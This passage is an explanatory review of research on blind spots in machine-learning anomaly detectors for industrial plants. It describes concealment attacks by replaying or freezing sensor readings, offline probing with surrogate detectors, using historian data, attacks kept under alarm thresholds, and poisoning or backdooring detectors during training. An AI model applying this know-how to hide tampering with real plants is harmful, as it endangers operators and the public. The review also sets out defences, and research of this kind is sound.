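Replay can still leave traces, such as a jump in the readings where the recording begins or ends, or a disagreement between replayed channels and live ones. Neither was enough to reveal the replay at this budget, probably in part because the sodium loop hardly ever changed state. Blakely's software labelled 96.4% of the segments in its record as steady, and none as startup, shutdown or trouble. In a plant that steady, an old reading looks much like a current one. A detector would have more chance of catching a mismatch in a plant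 whose load changes through the day, but Blakely's data aren't enough to tell how much more.

### From the simulator to the plant

Oscillating flow exposed a different problem, which is that the best classical detector did far worse on the plant than on the simulator. It flagged every disturbed reading on the simulator but only 6% on the plant, with the same budget and the same construction of the disturbance. At one decision every 30 seconds, an hour of oscillation on the plant would produce about seven flagged readings on average, whereas tests on the simulator alone would have led one to expect 120. Operators might well notice the oscillation anyway, because 6% is still 60 times the false-alarm rate.

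The neural family did worst on the plant overall. On the simulator, its best detector flagged all of the drifting readings and 90% of those from the unstable control loop, compared with 10% and 1% on the plant. Blakely cites a similar result from Hartung and colleagues, who tested 30 methods on natural process faults and found much lower scores on two pilot plants than researchers usually report for Tennessee Eastman.

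The study can't show why detection fell. It compares a simulated chemical process with a real plant that carries sodium, so the effect of simulation can't be separated from the effect of the process. Blakely sized each disturbance to the normal range of the channel it affected, and those ranges differ between the two. Four of the detectors also average the 30 highest sensor scores at each moment, and 30 is about a fifth of the plant's channels but more than half of the simulator's.

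The detectors' ranking carried over between the two processes better than their detection rates did. At the 0.1% budget, about 22% of detector pairs swapped places. Blakely measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings for the same disturbance on the two processes had a median coefficient of 0.598. Rankings for different disturbances on the same process agreed less, at 0.422 on the plant and 0.484 on the simulator. The choice of disturbance therefore changed the ranking more than the choice of process did, which is expected if a detector's weaknesses come largely from its scoring rule. The evidence is limited because there were only 10 or 11 detectors, and Blakely claims a positive association between the two processes' rankings but not a statistically significant one.

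Several features of the study limit how far its detection rates apply elsewhere. The rates would probably be lower against an adversary who tailors disturbances to the detector. The test period lay inside the training period, which may have helped or hurt some detectors more than others. The disturbances were added to existing recordings, so the controllers never reacted to them. The study covered only two processes, both steady, so it provides little evidence about plants that start up and shut down often. The result for constant offsets is more secure than the rest because it follows from subtraction.

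### Relations, history and spread

In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) listed the properties a detector might check and tested whether published detectors checked them. Spatial consistency means that sensors agree with one another at a given moment. Temporal consistency means that each reading follows plausibly from the ones before it. Statistical consistency means that readings have their usual average and spread. Their example is a security camera showing old footage of a public square. The footage is consistent in itself, but the weather in it may not match the weather outside.

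They tested four detectors that learn from process data without an explicit physical model.

- PASAD, by Aoudi and colleagues, examines one sensor at a time and scores how far a stretch of its readings lies from the centre of normal behaviour.
- A rule miner, by Feng and colleagues, extracts rules that always held in training, including ones that link events at actuators to sensor readings.
- A one-sensor forecaster, by Urbina and colleagues, predicts the next reading from the previous 20 and accumulates the errors.
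- A classifier, by Chen and colleagues, looks at three sensors together, at two moments 100 time steps apart.

The simulated adversary had recordings of normal operation and could replace readings on their way to the detector, but didn't know the physics of the process or the detector's threshold. It replaced readings with constant values, random noise with a realistic average and spread, or replayed recordings. The table gives the detection rate for the original attacks and for the same attacks hidden by each kind of replacement, when the adversary could replace every reading the detector used.

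| Detector | Not hidden | Constant values | Random noise | Replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PASAD | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rule miner | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| One-sensor forecaster | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Three-sensor classifier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Erba and Tippenhauer had expected all four detectors to check temporal consistency, based on their designs. PASAD did not, and accepted noise that jumps in a physically impossible way as normal. The forecaster caught the noise at full strength but missed a quieter version that was just as implausible. Erba and Tippenhauer had also expected the rule miner to check spatial consistency, because it combines all 43 variables of a simulated water network. But its detection rate fell to about 0.01 when the adversary replaced only four of the variables with constants or replayed values, although these should have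 been inconsistent with the 39 genuine ones. The classifier did much better, still catching 77% of the anomalous readings when two of its three sensors were replayed.

The success of constant values is the most surprising, because a human operator would spot a flat line at once. The three detectors missed them for different reasons. PASAD gave them a low score because a sensor's average lies near the centre of normal behaviour. The forecaster accumulated no error because it predicted the same flat line. The rule miner's event rules apply only when something happens, so a plant that appears to be standing still triggers none of them. PCA caught the frozen sensors in Blakely's study because they were far from their normal level. A sensor frozen at its average has an unremarkable level, and a detector that scores change registers unusually little.

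The experiments have weaknesses. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from their published descriptions, and couldn't reproduce the rule miner's original results on SWaT or WADI. They also read PASAD's threshold off a graph. Three of the four detectors missed at least a third of the anomalous readings even when nothing was hidden, and the fourth monitored only three simulated sensors. A follow-up, Erba and Tippenhauer (2022), *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, tested six detectors and again found them generally susceptible. For each detector, at least one of these generic methods worked better than earlier attacks designed for neural networks.

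### Labels in place of numbers

Some detectors lose information before they score anything. Process mining, a technique for learning the usual order of events from logs, works on labels such as "low", "medium" and "high", so someone must first convert continuous readings into labels. If a thermometer's labels are "below 58°C", "58 to 62°C" and "above 62°C", the detector can't distinguish 63°C from 80°C, however well it has learned the order of the labels.

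Lenz, Raab and colleagues ran into this problem at RWTH Aachen University while trying to build one detector for both network traffic and physical readings (*On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, 2026). They compared three ways of setting the boundaries between labels. Quantiles put equal numbers of readings under each label, while k-means and Jenks are used to find natural clusters.

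| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantiles | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| k-means | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Jenks | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and precision is the share of alarms that are real. Quantiles scored highest on both, so an engineer who picked the boundaries by accuracy would have chosen them, but the resulting detector was the least sensitive of the three and flagged almost none of the anomalous readings. Because most of the data are normal, a detector that never raised an alarm would be about as accurate. On a measure that credits detecting attacks as events, quantiles scored 0.14 and the other two methods scored 0.52. Lenz and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric, and add that they chose among methods using labelled attacks, which a real plant wouldn't have.

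Their work also covers a popular kind of network detector that learns the time between data packets and doesn't read their contents, so it doesn't flag a false temperature sent on schedule. In their simulation, the gaps between packets on one wired link averaged 46.06 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 0.37. On a wireless link with heavy interference, the average was almost the same but the standard deviation was 1.47. The detector can't tell interference from an attack, so a plant that switches to wireless must either accept more false alarms or loosen the threshold and miss more attacks.

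### Reconstructing what was never normal

Bouman and Heskes showed that an autoencoder can accurately reconstruct anomalies that lie between clusters of normal data, as well as readings far outside the normal data. They trained one autoencoder on images of the digits 0 and 1, then generated an image that mixed features of both. The network reconstructed the mixture with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on any training image was 1.61. In a plant with two normal modes, such as full load and standby, a detector of this kind could similarly miss an abnormal state that combines parts of each.

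Which anomalies a network misses depends partly on its activation function, the rule that turns each unit's input into its output. Networks with ReLU units are the most likely to miss anomalies far from the normal data. Sigmoid units level off at high and low inputs, so the error usually rises far from normal data, as it should. But when Bouman and Heskes trained a sigmoid network on two clusters, a band of low error appeared between them, where the two fitted curves overlapped. Replacing ReLU with sigmoid units would therefore reduce the blind spot far from normal data but might leave one between clusters. Sigmoid units are also harder to train in deep networks.

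Some surprising reconstructions are not faults. One region of low error in the 0-and-1 network contained slanted 1s, which are rare but normal. A person had to look at the images to tell this case from a fault. Operators would need someone who understands the process to make the same judgement about plant readings.

Contaminated training data cause another kind of miss. Bouman and Heskes review several studies which found that autoencoders easily learn to reconstruct anomalies in the training set. If a valve had been leaking throughout the period stored in the historian, the network would learn the leak as part of normal operation.

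### Which misses survive retraining

A detector with a consistent blind spot misses the same kind of anomaly every time, and retrained or similar detectors often miss it too. Whether retraining removes a miss depends on what caused it.

Retraining changes a detector's fitted numbers but not what it computes from the readings. In the extreme case, Stide, more normal recordings can only add sequences to its store, so with the same window length they may cause new misses but can't fix old ones. Change-point detection ignores a constant offset whatever data it trains on. Tan and Maxion call such limits "immutable" and expect them to persist across datasets. Blakely's results support this for misses, since the same detectors missed constant offsets and replay on both processes. But the collapse on oscillating flow shows that a detector's successes may not carry over.

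Other misses come from the data. For instance, retraining the US nuclear regulator's pump detector on the same seven inputs would do little to help it detect the heat exchanger leak, which those inputs barely reflect. Adding a relevant sensor might help. Cleaner recordings might help with the leaking valve, but only if someone knows that the old ones contain a fault.

Some misses depend partly on chance. Blakely trained every detector with five random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices during training. Six of the 11 detectors had the same AUC to four decimal places with every seed. The autoencoder's AUC varied, with a standard deviation of up to 0.125 for a single disturbance and severity on the plant, so retraining could change what it misses. The training data stayed the same throughout, so the six stable detectors could still vary if trained on a different month's recordings.

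Erba and Tippenhauer tested the effects of training and inputs separately. Chen's classifier had been trained on both normal and anomalous examples, so they trained a similar model on normal data alone, and it resisted the false readings just as well. They then returned to the original kind of training and removed inputs. Without readings from the second moment, the classifier's detection rate fell from 1.00 to zero when each sensor showed its median value. When it received readings from only one sensor, at both moments, every replacement they tried reduced the rate to zero.

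## How blind spots can be found without touching the plant

Blind spots that come from the scoring rule or the training data are part of the fitted model, so anyone with a copy of the model, or a close enough imitation, can search for them without contact with the running plant. For example, a detector that ignores constant offsets in a control room will also ignore them on a laptop. This kind of search is called offline probing, and the reliability of its results depends on how closely the copy matches the detector in use.

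### Four things to know about a detector

Research on attacks against machine learning usually divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the set of inputs, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Erba, Taormina and colleagues took this list from earlier work by Biggio and colleagues and applied it to industrial detectors in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2020).

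The training data are recordings of normal operation, and they show which relations between sensors the detector has probably learned. Plant engineers and contractors with access to the historian can read them, and a vendor that fitted the model may have kept them. In the example of the two thermometers on one pipe, a few hours of readings are enough to show that A and B always agree, so a detector fitted to them will respond mainly to disagreement.

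Researchers can use a simulator instead of recordings if it resembles the process. The Tennessee Eastman simulator is public, and they can run it under conditions for which no plant would give them data. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses it to measure a detector's blind spot across three production modes, which make the two products in ratios of 50/50, 90/10 and 10/90. But the simulator doesn't represent any particular plant. Going by Blakely's comparison, a simulator is more useful for suggesting what kind of change a detector will miss than for estimating how often it will miss it.

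The sensor set is the list of readings the detector receives. Engineering documents and configuration files may contain it, and many plant staff would know it. Even without the model, an engineer who knew which quantities the US nuclear regulator's pump detector used could have predicted that it would struggle with a leaking heat exchanger. Erba and colleagues distinguish between the sensors an adversary can read and those they can alter, because an adversary may be able to read many but alter only a few.

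Knowing the learning algorithm means knowing what the detector computes from the readings. Much of this is public, since researchers publish their designs and anyone who buys a product can study it. Knowing the algorithm is enough to find some blind spots, such as the failure of change-point detection to notice constant offsets. Knowing only the method's name is not enough, because detectors with the same name can be built differently, as the two change-point detectors in Blakely's studies were.

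The trained parameters are the model's fitted numbers and the threshold. They are usually the hardest item for an outsider to get, because they exist only where someone has fitted or installed the detector. Knowing them turns a rough idea of a blind spot into an exact one. Anyone could guess that the thermometer detector tolerates equal shifts in A and B, but only someone who knows the threshold can tell how unequal the shifts may be.

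Someone who has the other three items can sometimes work out the parameters. Five of Blakely's 11 detectors have no random step in training, so the same data and settings always produce the same model. Keeping the parameters of such a detector secret adds little protection if the data and settings are known.

Papers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the detector's internal workings and black-box if not, but "black-box" covers several different situations, so two black-box results can rest on very different assumptions. In the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021), a black-box attacker can submit inputs and see how the model classifies them. The black-box attacker in Erba and colleagues' study can't submit any, because a failed attempt on a running plant might raise an alarm. This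 attacker has recordings of normal operation and knows only that the detector uses deep learning.

### Trials that nobody sees

Offline probing is powerful mainly because failed attempts alert nobody. In the matched tests on the hydraulic rig, random changes triggered an alarm in 95.9% of cases. Someone guessing at random on a live system would therefore have about a 4% chance of getting the first change past the detector, and would more likely alert the operators. On a copy, the same person could discard every failure and keep the roughly one guess in 25 that passed. Not all of these would be harmful, so a useful search would need more guesses.

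Searching on a copy of the detector is much faster than testing changes on the live plant. Chebolu and colleagues report that one numerical search for a harmful change took 5.9 milliseconds, or about 600,000 searches an hour. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 120 decisions in that time. A copy also shows the score, so the searcher can see how close each failed attempt came, whereas an outsider watching a plant would at best see whether the operators reacted.

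Defenders can run the same search, and they have all four items.

A trial on a copy tests only the detector, which is one layer of protection. It can't show whether the physical change would cause damage, whether a limit alarm or a relief valve would act first, or whether an operator would notice something odd. It also can't show how close the real readings are to the threshold on a given day. If the copy is poor, the trial can also wrongly predict how the real detector would respond.

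### The intrusion detectors of 2002

The idea predates the use of neural networks in plants. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied pH, a detector that learns a program's normal system calls in much the same way as stide. They chose it mainly because its full source code was available. They argued that an attacker would know how such a detector works anyway, because the code of a widely used product is very hard to keep secret.

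The detector's record of normal behaviour differed from machine to machine, but Wagner and Soto argued that this was a weak obstacle too. Computers with the same software and configuration behave alike, so someone could examine several of them and keep only the behaviour common to all. The resulting record would be incomplete, but that wouldn't hinder an attacker, because anything that counts as normal under it should also count as normal under the target's fuller record.

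Wagner and Soto showed that the analysis could take place entirely in advance, and they turned an existing attack program into a version that pH didn't detect. They assumed that the attacker could take control of a program without leaving a trace in its system calls, which they said holds for many common attacks but not all. Also in 2002, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion's *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits* showed that someone could study an intrusion detector beforehand to find behaviour it would accept.

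The argument about similar machines is weaker for industrial plants. A company can make the same product in two factories with vastly different control systems, according to *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Normal data from one factory might then reveal little about the other, so an adversary interested in one plant would want that plant's own data.

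### What recordings of normal operation are enough for

Erba and colleagues measured how much such data help an attacker. Their main target was an autoencoder that flags a reading when its average squared reconstruction error is too high. They tested it on a simulated water network with 43 sensors and on 82 sensors from the WADI testbed. Its false-alarm rate was about 1% on both. They then simulated adversaries who altered the readings during each staged attack to hide it from the detector.

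One adversary knew the detector fully and could check altered readings against it, while the other had only recordings of normal operation. The table gives the detector's recall, or detection rate.

| What the adversary knew and could alter | Simulated network | WADI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing hidden | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Full knowledge, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Normal data only, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.31 |
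| Full knowledge, one controller's sensors | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Normal data only, one controller's sensors | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| As above, and unable to read any other sensors | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The study's best-known result is that an adversary with full knowledge cut recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering only 4 of the 82 sensors. The detector missed 32% of the anomalous readings when nobody was hiding them and 88% under this attack.

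Knowing the detector's internal workings made no difference on the simulated network, where recall fell to 0.14 either way. It made a large difference on WADI, a real testbed, where recall against an adversary who controlled every sensor was 0.31 if the adversary had only normal data and 0.07 if the adversary had full knowledge. Keeping the model secret therefore seems to have some value, which tests on simulated data alone would not have shown.

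Limiting how much data the adversary had did little to protect the detector. When the adversary had only 5% of the normal recordings, the detector's recall on the simulated network was 0.22, compared with 0.14 when the adversary had all of them. On WADI, where 5% was about 16 hours of operation, recall was 0.24 with 5% of the data and 0.31 with all of it. The amount of data evidently wasn't what constrained the adversary on WADI, and chance differences in training could explain a gap of this size.

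Replaying old readings did much worse unless the adversary controlled nearly all the sensors. On the simulated network, replay hid the attacks only with at least 40 of the 43 sensors. With fewer, it made the detector flag more readings than before, because the old values didn't fit the live ones around them. So this autoencoder does check relations between sensors, and an adversary who can alter only a few has to know those relations, which can be learned from recordings of normal operation.

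The readings prepared from normal data also got past two other types of detector, one built on a recurrent network and the other on a convolutional network. Without concealment, these had recall of 0.63 and 0.67 on the simulated network. The recurrent detector was the most vulnerable of the three, and the convolutional one did about as well as the autoencoder. Erba and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't depend on the type of reconstruction-based detector. The evidence for this is narrow, because they rebuilt the two extra detectors from published descriptions and tested them only on simulated data. All three detectors also learned from the same recordings and scored the same quantity, average squared error.

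*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zizzo and colleagues, which also found that an attacker who controlled only some of the variables could still manipulate recurrent detectors.

### Searching a substitute model

A surrogate is a substitute detector trained to behave like one the searcher can't access. The searcher hopes the surrogate's blind spots transfer, meaning that they also exist in the real detector.

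Chebolu and colleagues tested this on the hydraulic rig with 60 fixed pairs of channels, again measuring harm as the shift in the task model's output, in standardised units. With full knowledge of the detector and the task model, the median harm was 0.155. They then replaced both models with surrogates. When the surrogates had the same architecture as the originals but were trained on between 10% and 100% of the data, or started from different random weights, the median harm ranged from 0.058 to 0.156. With a different architecture, it was 0.089.

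The imperfect copies therefore kept between 37% and all of the effect. The one with a different architecture kept 57%, more than some copies with the right architecture.

An inaccurate surrogate of the task model makes the change less harmful than intended, while an inaccurate surrogate of the detector leaves more evidence in the real detector's residual. That evidence, calculated with a linear approximation, had a median below 0.000001 for surrogates with the same architecture and was 0.000017 for the one with a different architecture, at least 17 times as much. The surrogate results show that harm transfers, but they don't include how many of the changes would have raised an alarm.

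An earlier study, *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022), tested surrogates simpler than their targets. The targets included MSCRED, which reconstructs patterns of correlation between sensors, and MTAD-GAT, a network that learns which sensors influence one another. The table shows F1 scores under the stronger of the study's two main attack methods. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

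| Detector and data | No attack | Full knowledge | Surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSCRED, synthetic data | 0.890 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
| MTAD-GAT, Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| MTAD-GAT, soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT, computer servers | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

In these four tests, attacks using the surrogate caused between 59% and 85% of the loss caused by attacks with full knowledge of the detector. However, much of the damage was false alarms. Under the full-knowledge attack, MSCRED's scores stayed above the threshold throughout, so it flagged everything. Making a detector useless can be serious, but this is the opposite of a blind spot, and operators would notice it at once. These figures are better evidence that a surrogate's sensitivities resemble the target's than that an adversary could use a surrogate to hide a fault.

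Tariq and colleagues also tested a detector that the Korean Aerospace Research Institute used to monitor a satellite. Changes designed on a surrogate raised the detector's prediction errors in all ten subsystems, though less than changes designed on the detector itself. The researchers reported the weakness, the detector's developers reproduced it, and the system was offline while they looked for a defence. The study assumed that training data for the surrogate were public or could be obtained from simulations, which the researchers acknowledge may not be true for a closed system.

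### When findings transfer

Studies from neighbouring fields show that evasion learned against one detector can transfer unreliably to another. *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026) covers programs that learn to scan a computer network without being flagged. Programs trained against a detector made of decision trees evaded a neural-network detector between 96.8% and 99.8% of the time. In the opposite direction, the rate was 65.0%. A program trained against another kind of neural network evaded the decision trees only 0.4% of the time. The experiments don't show why the rates differ, and each rate comes from just 25 runs with a single random seed.

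Surrogate attacks failed more clearly in *CITADEL* (2026), which describes a two-stage detector for radio jamming in industrial wireless networks. The researchers trained surrogates on data from the same distribution as the detector's, but attacks designed on them succeeded less than 2% of the time in each of seven categories. Access to similar data is not always enough. The low rate may be due as much to the strength of this detector as to a failure of transfer. Another black-box method did better, getting past the second stage 18.5% of the time in a category new to the detector.

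Attackers and defenders would both benefit from knowing in advance which surrogates are good guides, but a surrogate's own resistance to attack is little help in predicting this. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) examines whether findings transfer better from surrogates that are harder to attack. For image classifiers, the correlation ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack method. The comparison showed no consistent relation, though it used only about ten models, too few to rule out a moderate one.

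The cause of an industrial detector's blind spot is probably the best guide to whether it can be found without touching the plant. If the scoring rule causes the blind spot, any detector with the same rule has it. For instance, you don't need plant data to find that change-point detection is blind to constant offsets.

Shared training data have a similar effect. Two networks with different architectures, trained on the thermometers' readings, will both learn that A equals B, because that is the main regularity in the data. Both will therefore tend to miss a shift that keeps the two equal. This would explain why the same altered readings worked against all three of Erba and colleagues' detectors, which shared their data and scoring rule.

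Blind spots that depend on chance, like those Bouman and Heskes saw appear and disappear with the random seed, are much less likely to transfer, because a surrogate could easily have one that the real detector lacks. Someone working only with a surrogate would have trouble telling these from lasting weaknesses, although a blind spot that recurs in several independently trained surrogates is more likely to be lasting.

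The real detector may also catch a change that the surrogate misses if it receives an extra reading, such as the current drawn by the heater that warms the pipe. A surrogate can also go out of date, as most of the thresholds in Shi and colleagues' test did. The plant may have changed since the surrogate was fitted to last year's recordings, and the real detector may have a different threshold if the operators have retrained it.

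### The historian as a target

Recordings of normal operation are very useful to anyone searching for blind spots, so the database that holds them, called the historian, needs protection. Cary and Cebul made this their first recommendation in November 2020, because the historian's data can train models that attackers might use to prepare.

Their main example was a model of the plant, not of its detector. Researchers had built a working model of a water treatment testbed from historian data alone. They searched the model and found 27 attacks that made a simulated tank overflow, and further tests showed that the attacks carried over to the real testbed. The testbed lacked the offline mechanical safeguards that might have prevented an overflow in a real plant. Cary and Cebul note that commercial modelling tools couldn't then simulate a plant from historian data alone.

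An adversary can use the historian's data to learn how the process would respond to a harmful change and to build a surrogate detector. The historian also lists many of the sensors, which is part of the second item of knowledge. Copying it doesn't alter any reading in the plant, so a detector that watches the process can't detect the theft. Only security measures on the database and the surrounding network could detect it.

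Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to help mainly states that could already attack industrial systems. An attacker would still have to get into the network, move the data out and write code for obscure or proprietary communication protocols. In past operations, attackers had spent up to seven months inside a network before acting. AI systems write much better code now than they did in 2020, so the part of this judgement that rests on programming skill is out of date. Mechanical safeguards such as pressure relief valves are a more durable limit, because they are not connected to the network and work the same way whatever an attacker knows about the detector.

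## Using a known blind spot compared with attacking a live system

Finding a blind spot on a copy of a detector does no harm by itself. A live attack, which interferes with a running plant's readings, commands or detector, can do harm without that preparation, but the attacker then has to learn, while operators are watching, what the detector tolerates.

| | Using a blind spot found offline | Working it out on the running plant |
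| --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Data or a copy of the model for the search, then some way to affect the plant | Access to the plant's readings or commands throughout |
| Number of trials | As many as computing time allows | Few, because each failure may raise an alarm |
| Time pressure | None during the search | Each false reading has to be ready before the next sample |
| Risk of being noticed | None from the search itself, some from getting the data and from acting on the plant | Some at every attempt |
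| Reach across sites | Every site whose detector has the same blind spot | Usually one plant |
| Defender's response | Has to come before the blind spot is used | Can start with the first alarm |

An attacker can also combine the two approaches by searching for a blind spot offline and carrying out only the last step on the live plant. How much the offline search helps depends on which difficulties of a live attack it removes.

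### Four constraints on a live attack

Erba and colleagues describe four difficulties for anyone trying to hide an attack from a detector on a running plant.

Testing is risky because a failed attempt may set off an alarm. At the alarm rate measured for random changes on the hydraulic rig, someone guessing would set off about 23 alarms on average before the first change went undetected. Defenders can also see from each alarm when something happened and often which sensors were involved, so they can check instruments by hand, cut off remote access and look for an intruder.

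The attacker can usually alter only some of the sensors. In a water network, a pumping station may be kilometres from the reservoir and have its own controller. An attacker who breaks into one station controls only that station's readings.

The altered readings also have to agree with the unaltered ones and with what the sensors showed a moment earlier. This is why replay increased the number of alarms when the attacker controlled less than 95% of the sensors.

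The 95% figure comes from tests on the simulated network, using sets of sensors the researchers had picked to suit the attacker, so it is not a general rule. When the attacker controlled only the sensors connected to one controller, replay lowered recall on the same network from 0.60 to 0.36. On the WADI testbed, replaying only three well-chosen sensors lowered recall. When the attacker controlled every sensor, replay cut recall to zero on the simulated network and to 0.07 on WADI.

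Finally, an attacker has only a second to prepare each false reading, because WADI produces new readings every second. The white-box attack, which searched for acceptable readings at each step, took 0.60 seconds on average on a laptop, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so some steps probably took longer than a second. The black-box attack did its slow computation beforehand, using recordings of normal operation, and then needed about 5 milliseconds per step.

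Offline preparation therefore removes nearly all of the time pressure and the need for trials on the plant. It also helps with consistency, because normal recordings show how the sensors move together. But it doesn't give the attacker control of more sensors.

Erba and colleagues also tried their methods on the running testbed, where they trained the detector on 15 hours of normal data from 62 sensors and then disturbed the process in five ways. The detector caught four of the five disturbances, but none when the researchers replaced the sensor readings to hide them. This shows that concealment can work in real time on a physical process. However, the researchers simulated the interception of the readings instead of breaking into the network, and they assumed that the attacker controlled every sensor. The detector also raised two false alarms in seven hours of normal operation, each lasting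 ten minutes, which is about 5% of the time.

One defence is to authenticate sensor signals so the receiver can check that a reading came from the sensor. Erba and colleagues say full authentication would eventually prevent their attack at the process level but would somewhat hinder normal operation. Authentication would not help if the attacker had taken over the computer that runs the detector, or had no need to falsify readings.

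### How much harm fits beneath a threshold

An attacker who knows the threshold can do some harm even where the detector has no exact blind spot, by keeping each deviation small enough to avoid an alarm. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed measuring the largest deviation such an attacker could cause per unit of time and comparing it with the average time between false alarms. The detection rate can't measure this harm, because it is zero by definition for an attacker who always stays below the threshold. A lower threshold limits the harm but brings more false alarms. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the detector's model, statistical test and threshold, the same knowledge a perfect offline copy would provide.

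Some of the experiments used a room-sized water treatment plant. In one stage, a pump adds acid to keep the water's pH near 7, and water below pH 5 would damage the filter membranes and pipes. A detector with a simple model of this stage caught every attack in a first round of tests. The researchers then designed attacks to stay below the detection threshold and compared three models more detailed than the first. The attacker could bring the pH below 5 in under three minutes with two of these models, but needed more than five minutes with the most detailed one. Given enough time, the attacker could reach that level with any of them.

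The statistical test also mattered. Most of the earlier studies that Urbina and colleagues reviewed judged each residual separately. A detector can instead keep a running sum. At each reading, it adds the size of the residual, subtracts a fixed allowance for noise, and resets the sum to zero if it would go negative. It raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

If someone holds the difference between the two thermometers at a steady 0.5°C, a detector that checks single readings against 0.66°C never raises an alarm. The running sum, which subtracts an allowance of 0.25°C from each difference, grows by 0.25°C per reading and passes a threshold of 2°C at the ninth.

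Urbina and colleagues compared the two tests on a water tank. The controller stops the inflow when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an attacker has to hide an error of 0.3 metres to cause a spill. The single-reading test allowed spills unless its threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. The running sum prevented spills when set to give about one false alarm every 170 minutes, which is still more than eight a day for one tank. This rate is a rough estimate because the researchers had only eight hours of attack-free data.

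A detector that can't catch a careful attacker can therefore still slow one down. The attacker has to interfere for longer, which gives operators and other safeguards more time to notice. But this works only if the harmful change moves the residual. If both thermometers rise together, the residual doesn't change and the running sum doesn't grow. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge such cases, such as when an attacker controls every sensor and actuator.

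They also found that it is harder to tamper with actuators undetected than to falsify sensor readings, because an attacker who falsifies a reading knows exactly what the detector will receive, while one who tampers with a valve or generator has to predict how the plant will respond. In their power-grid simulation, consumers switching equipment on and off also changed the grid's frequency, so a cautious attacker would have to leave a margin for those changes. The simulated attacker had perfect knowledge of future demand, so the results are a worst case.

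The type of controller also affected the outcome. A controller that responds only to the current error let the attacker hold the frequency away from its target. One that also responds to the accumulated error brought the frequency back, although the temporary deviation could still be large. Urbina and colleagues note that a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can cause irreparable damage to generators. The type of controller made no such difference to the long-term effect of falsified sensor readings.

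### Harm without a false reading

When the simulated attacker tampered with the grid's actuators, the sensors still reported the true frequency. A blind spot can also matter when nobody tampers with anything, as with the stuck heater that goes unnoticed because the two thermometers agree.

EDF's clogging shutdowns are real examples. Parrino and colleagues report that a large majority of the models they tested identified two of the six clusters, but the models rarely caught the isolated events in three others. All the readings were genuine. Because many different models missed the same events, choosing another model from the same pool would probably not have helped much.

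Someone who knows of such a gap might try to cause a fault that the detector would miss, or leave one unrepaired. Authenticating the readings would offer no protection, because every reading would be true. The person would still need a way to affect the equipment, such as physical access, a maintenance role or control over commands. Locks, work permits, access controls and independent safety devices therefore remain useful even if the detector's weaknesses are fully known.

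### Changing the detector itself

An attacker can also create a blind spot by interfering with the detector's training. Poisoning adds false data to the training set, which shifts what the detector accepts as normal. In a backdoor attack, the false data train the detector to treat a particular signal as normal, and the attacker later uses that signal to hide something else.

Poisoning is a concern because operators often retrain detectors on recent readings as plants change over time. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested whether an attacker could use this retraining to gradually make an autoencoder accept an attack. The attacker knew everything about the detector, including its retraining schedule, but could use only data that raised no alarm. The same false readings went to both the controller and the detector.

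Kravchik and Shabtai tried to use poisoning to hide ten attacks from the SWaT recordings. They could not hide any at full size, but they hid four after making the attacks smaller. Adding two related sensors to the detector prevented poisoning from hiding three of these. The fourth was small enough to pass without poisoning, but when they halved the detector's threshold, poisoning could not hide it. These results are encouraging, but the study covers one type of detector on one testbed, and the poisoning methods were too slow to use in real time.

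Backdoors worked better in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023), which assumes that the attacker is an insider who can add data before training or an outside company that trains the model. Unlike most poisoning, a backdoor doesn't require the attacker to know in advance what the sensors will show during the attack, which is hard to predict without a precise simulator of the plant. Across 14 attacks on a simulated water network, the most effective backdoor lowered average recall from 0.58 to 0.19.

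These were the best results Walita and colleagues observed, and the method was less reliable than these figures suggest. On a second set of test data, the best backdoor reduced the detector's recall from 0.999 to 0.303. When the researchers repeated the training with ten random seeds, recall ranged from 0.443 to 0.552. In ordinary tests with the backdoor unused, the backdoored detector had a recall of about 0.47, compared with 0.60 for the untouched detector. An operator who tested a newly delivered model on staged faults might notice that drop.

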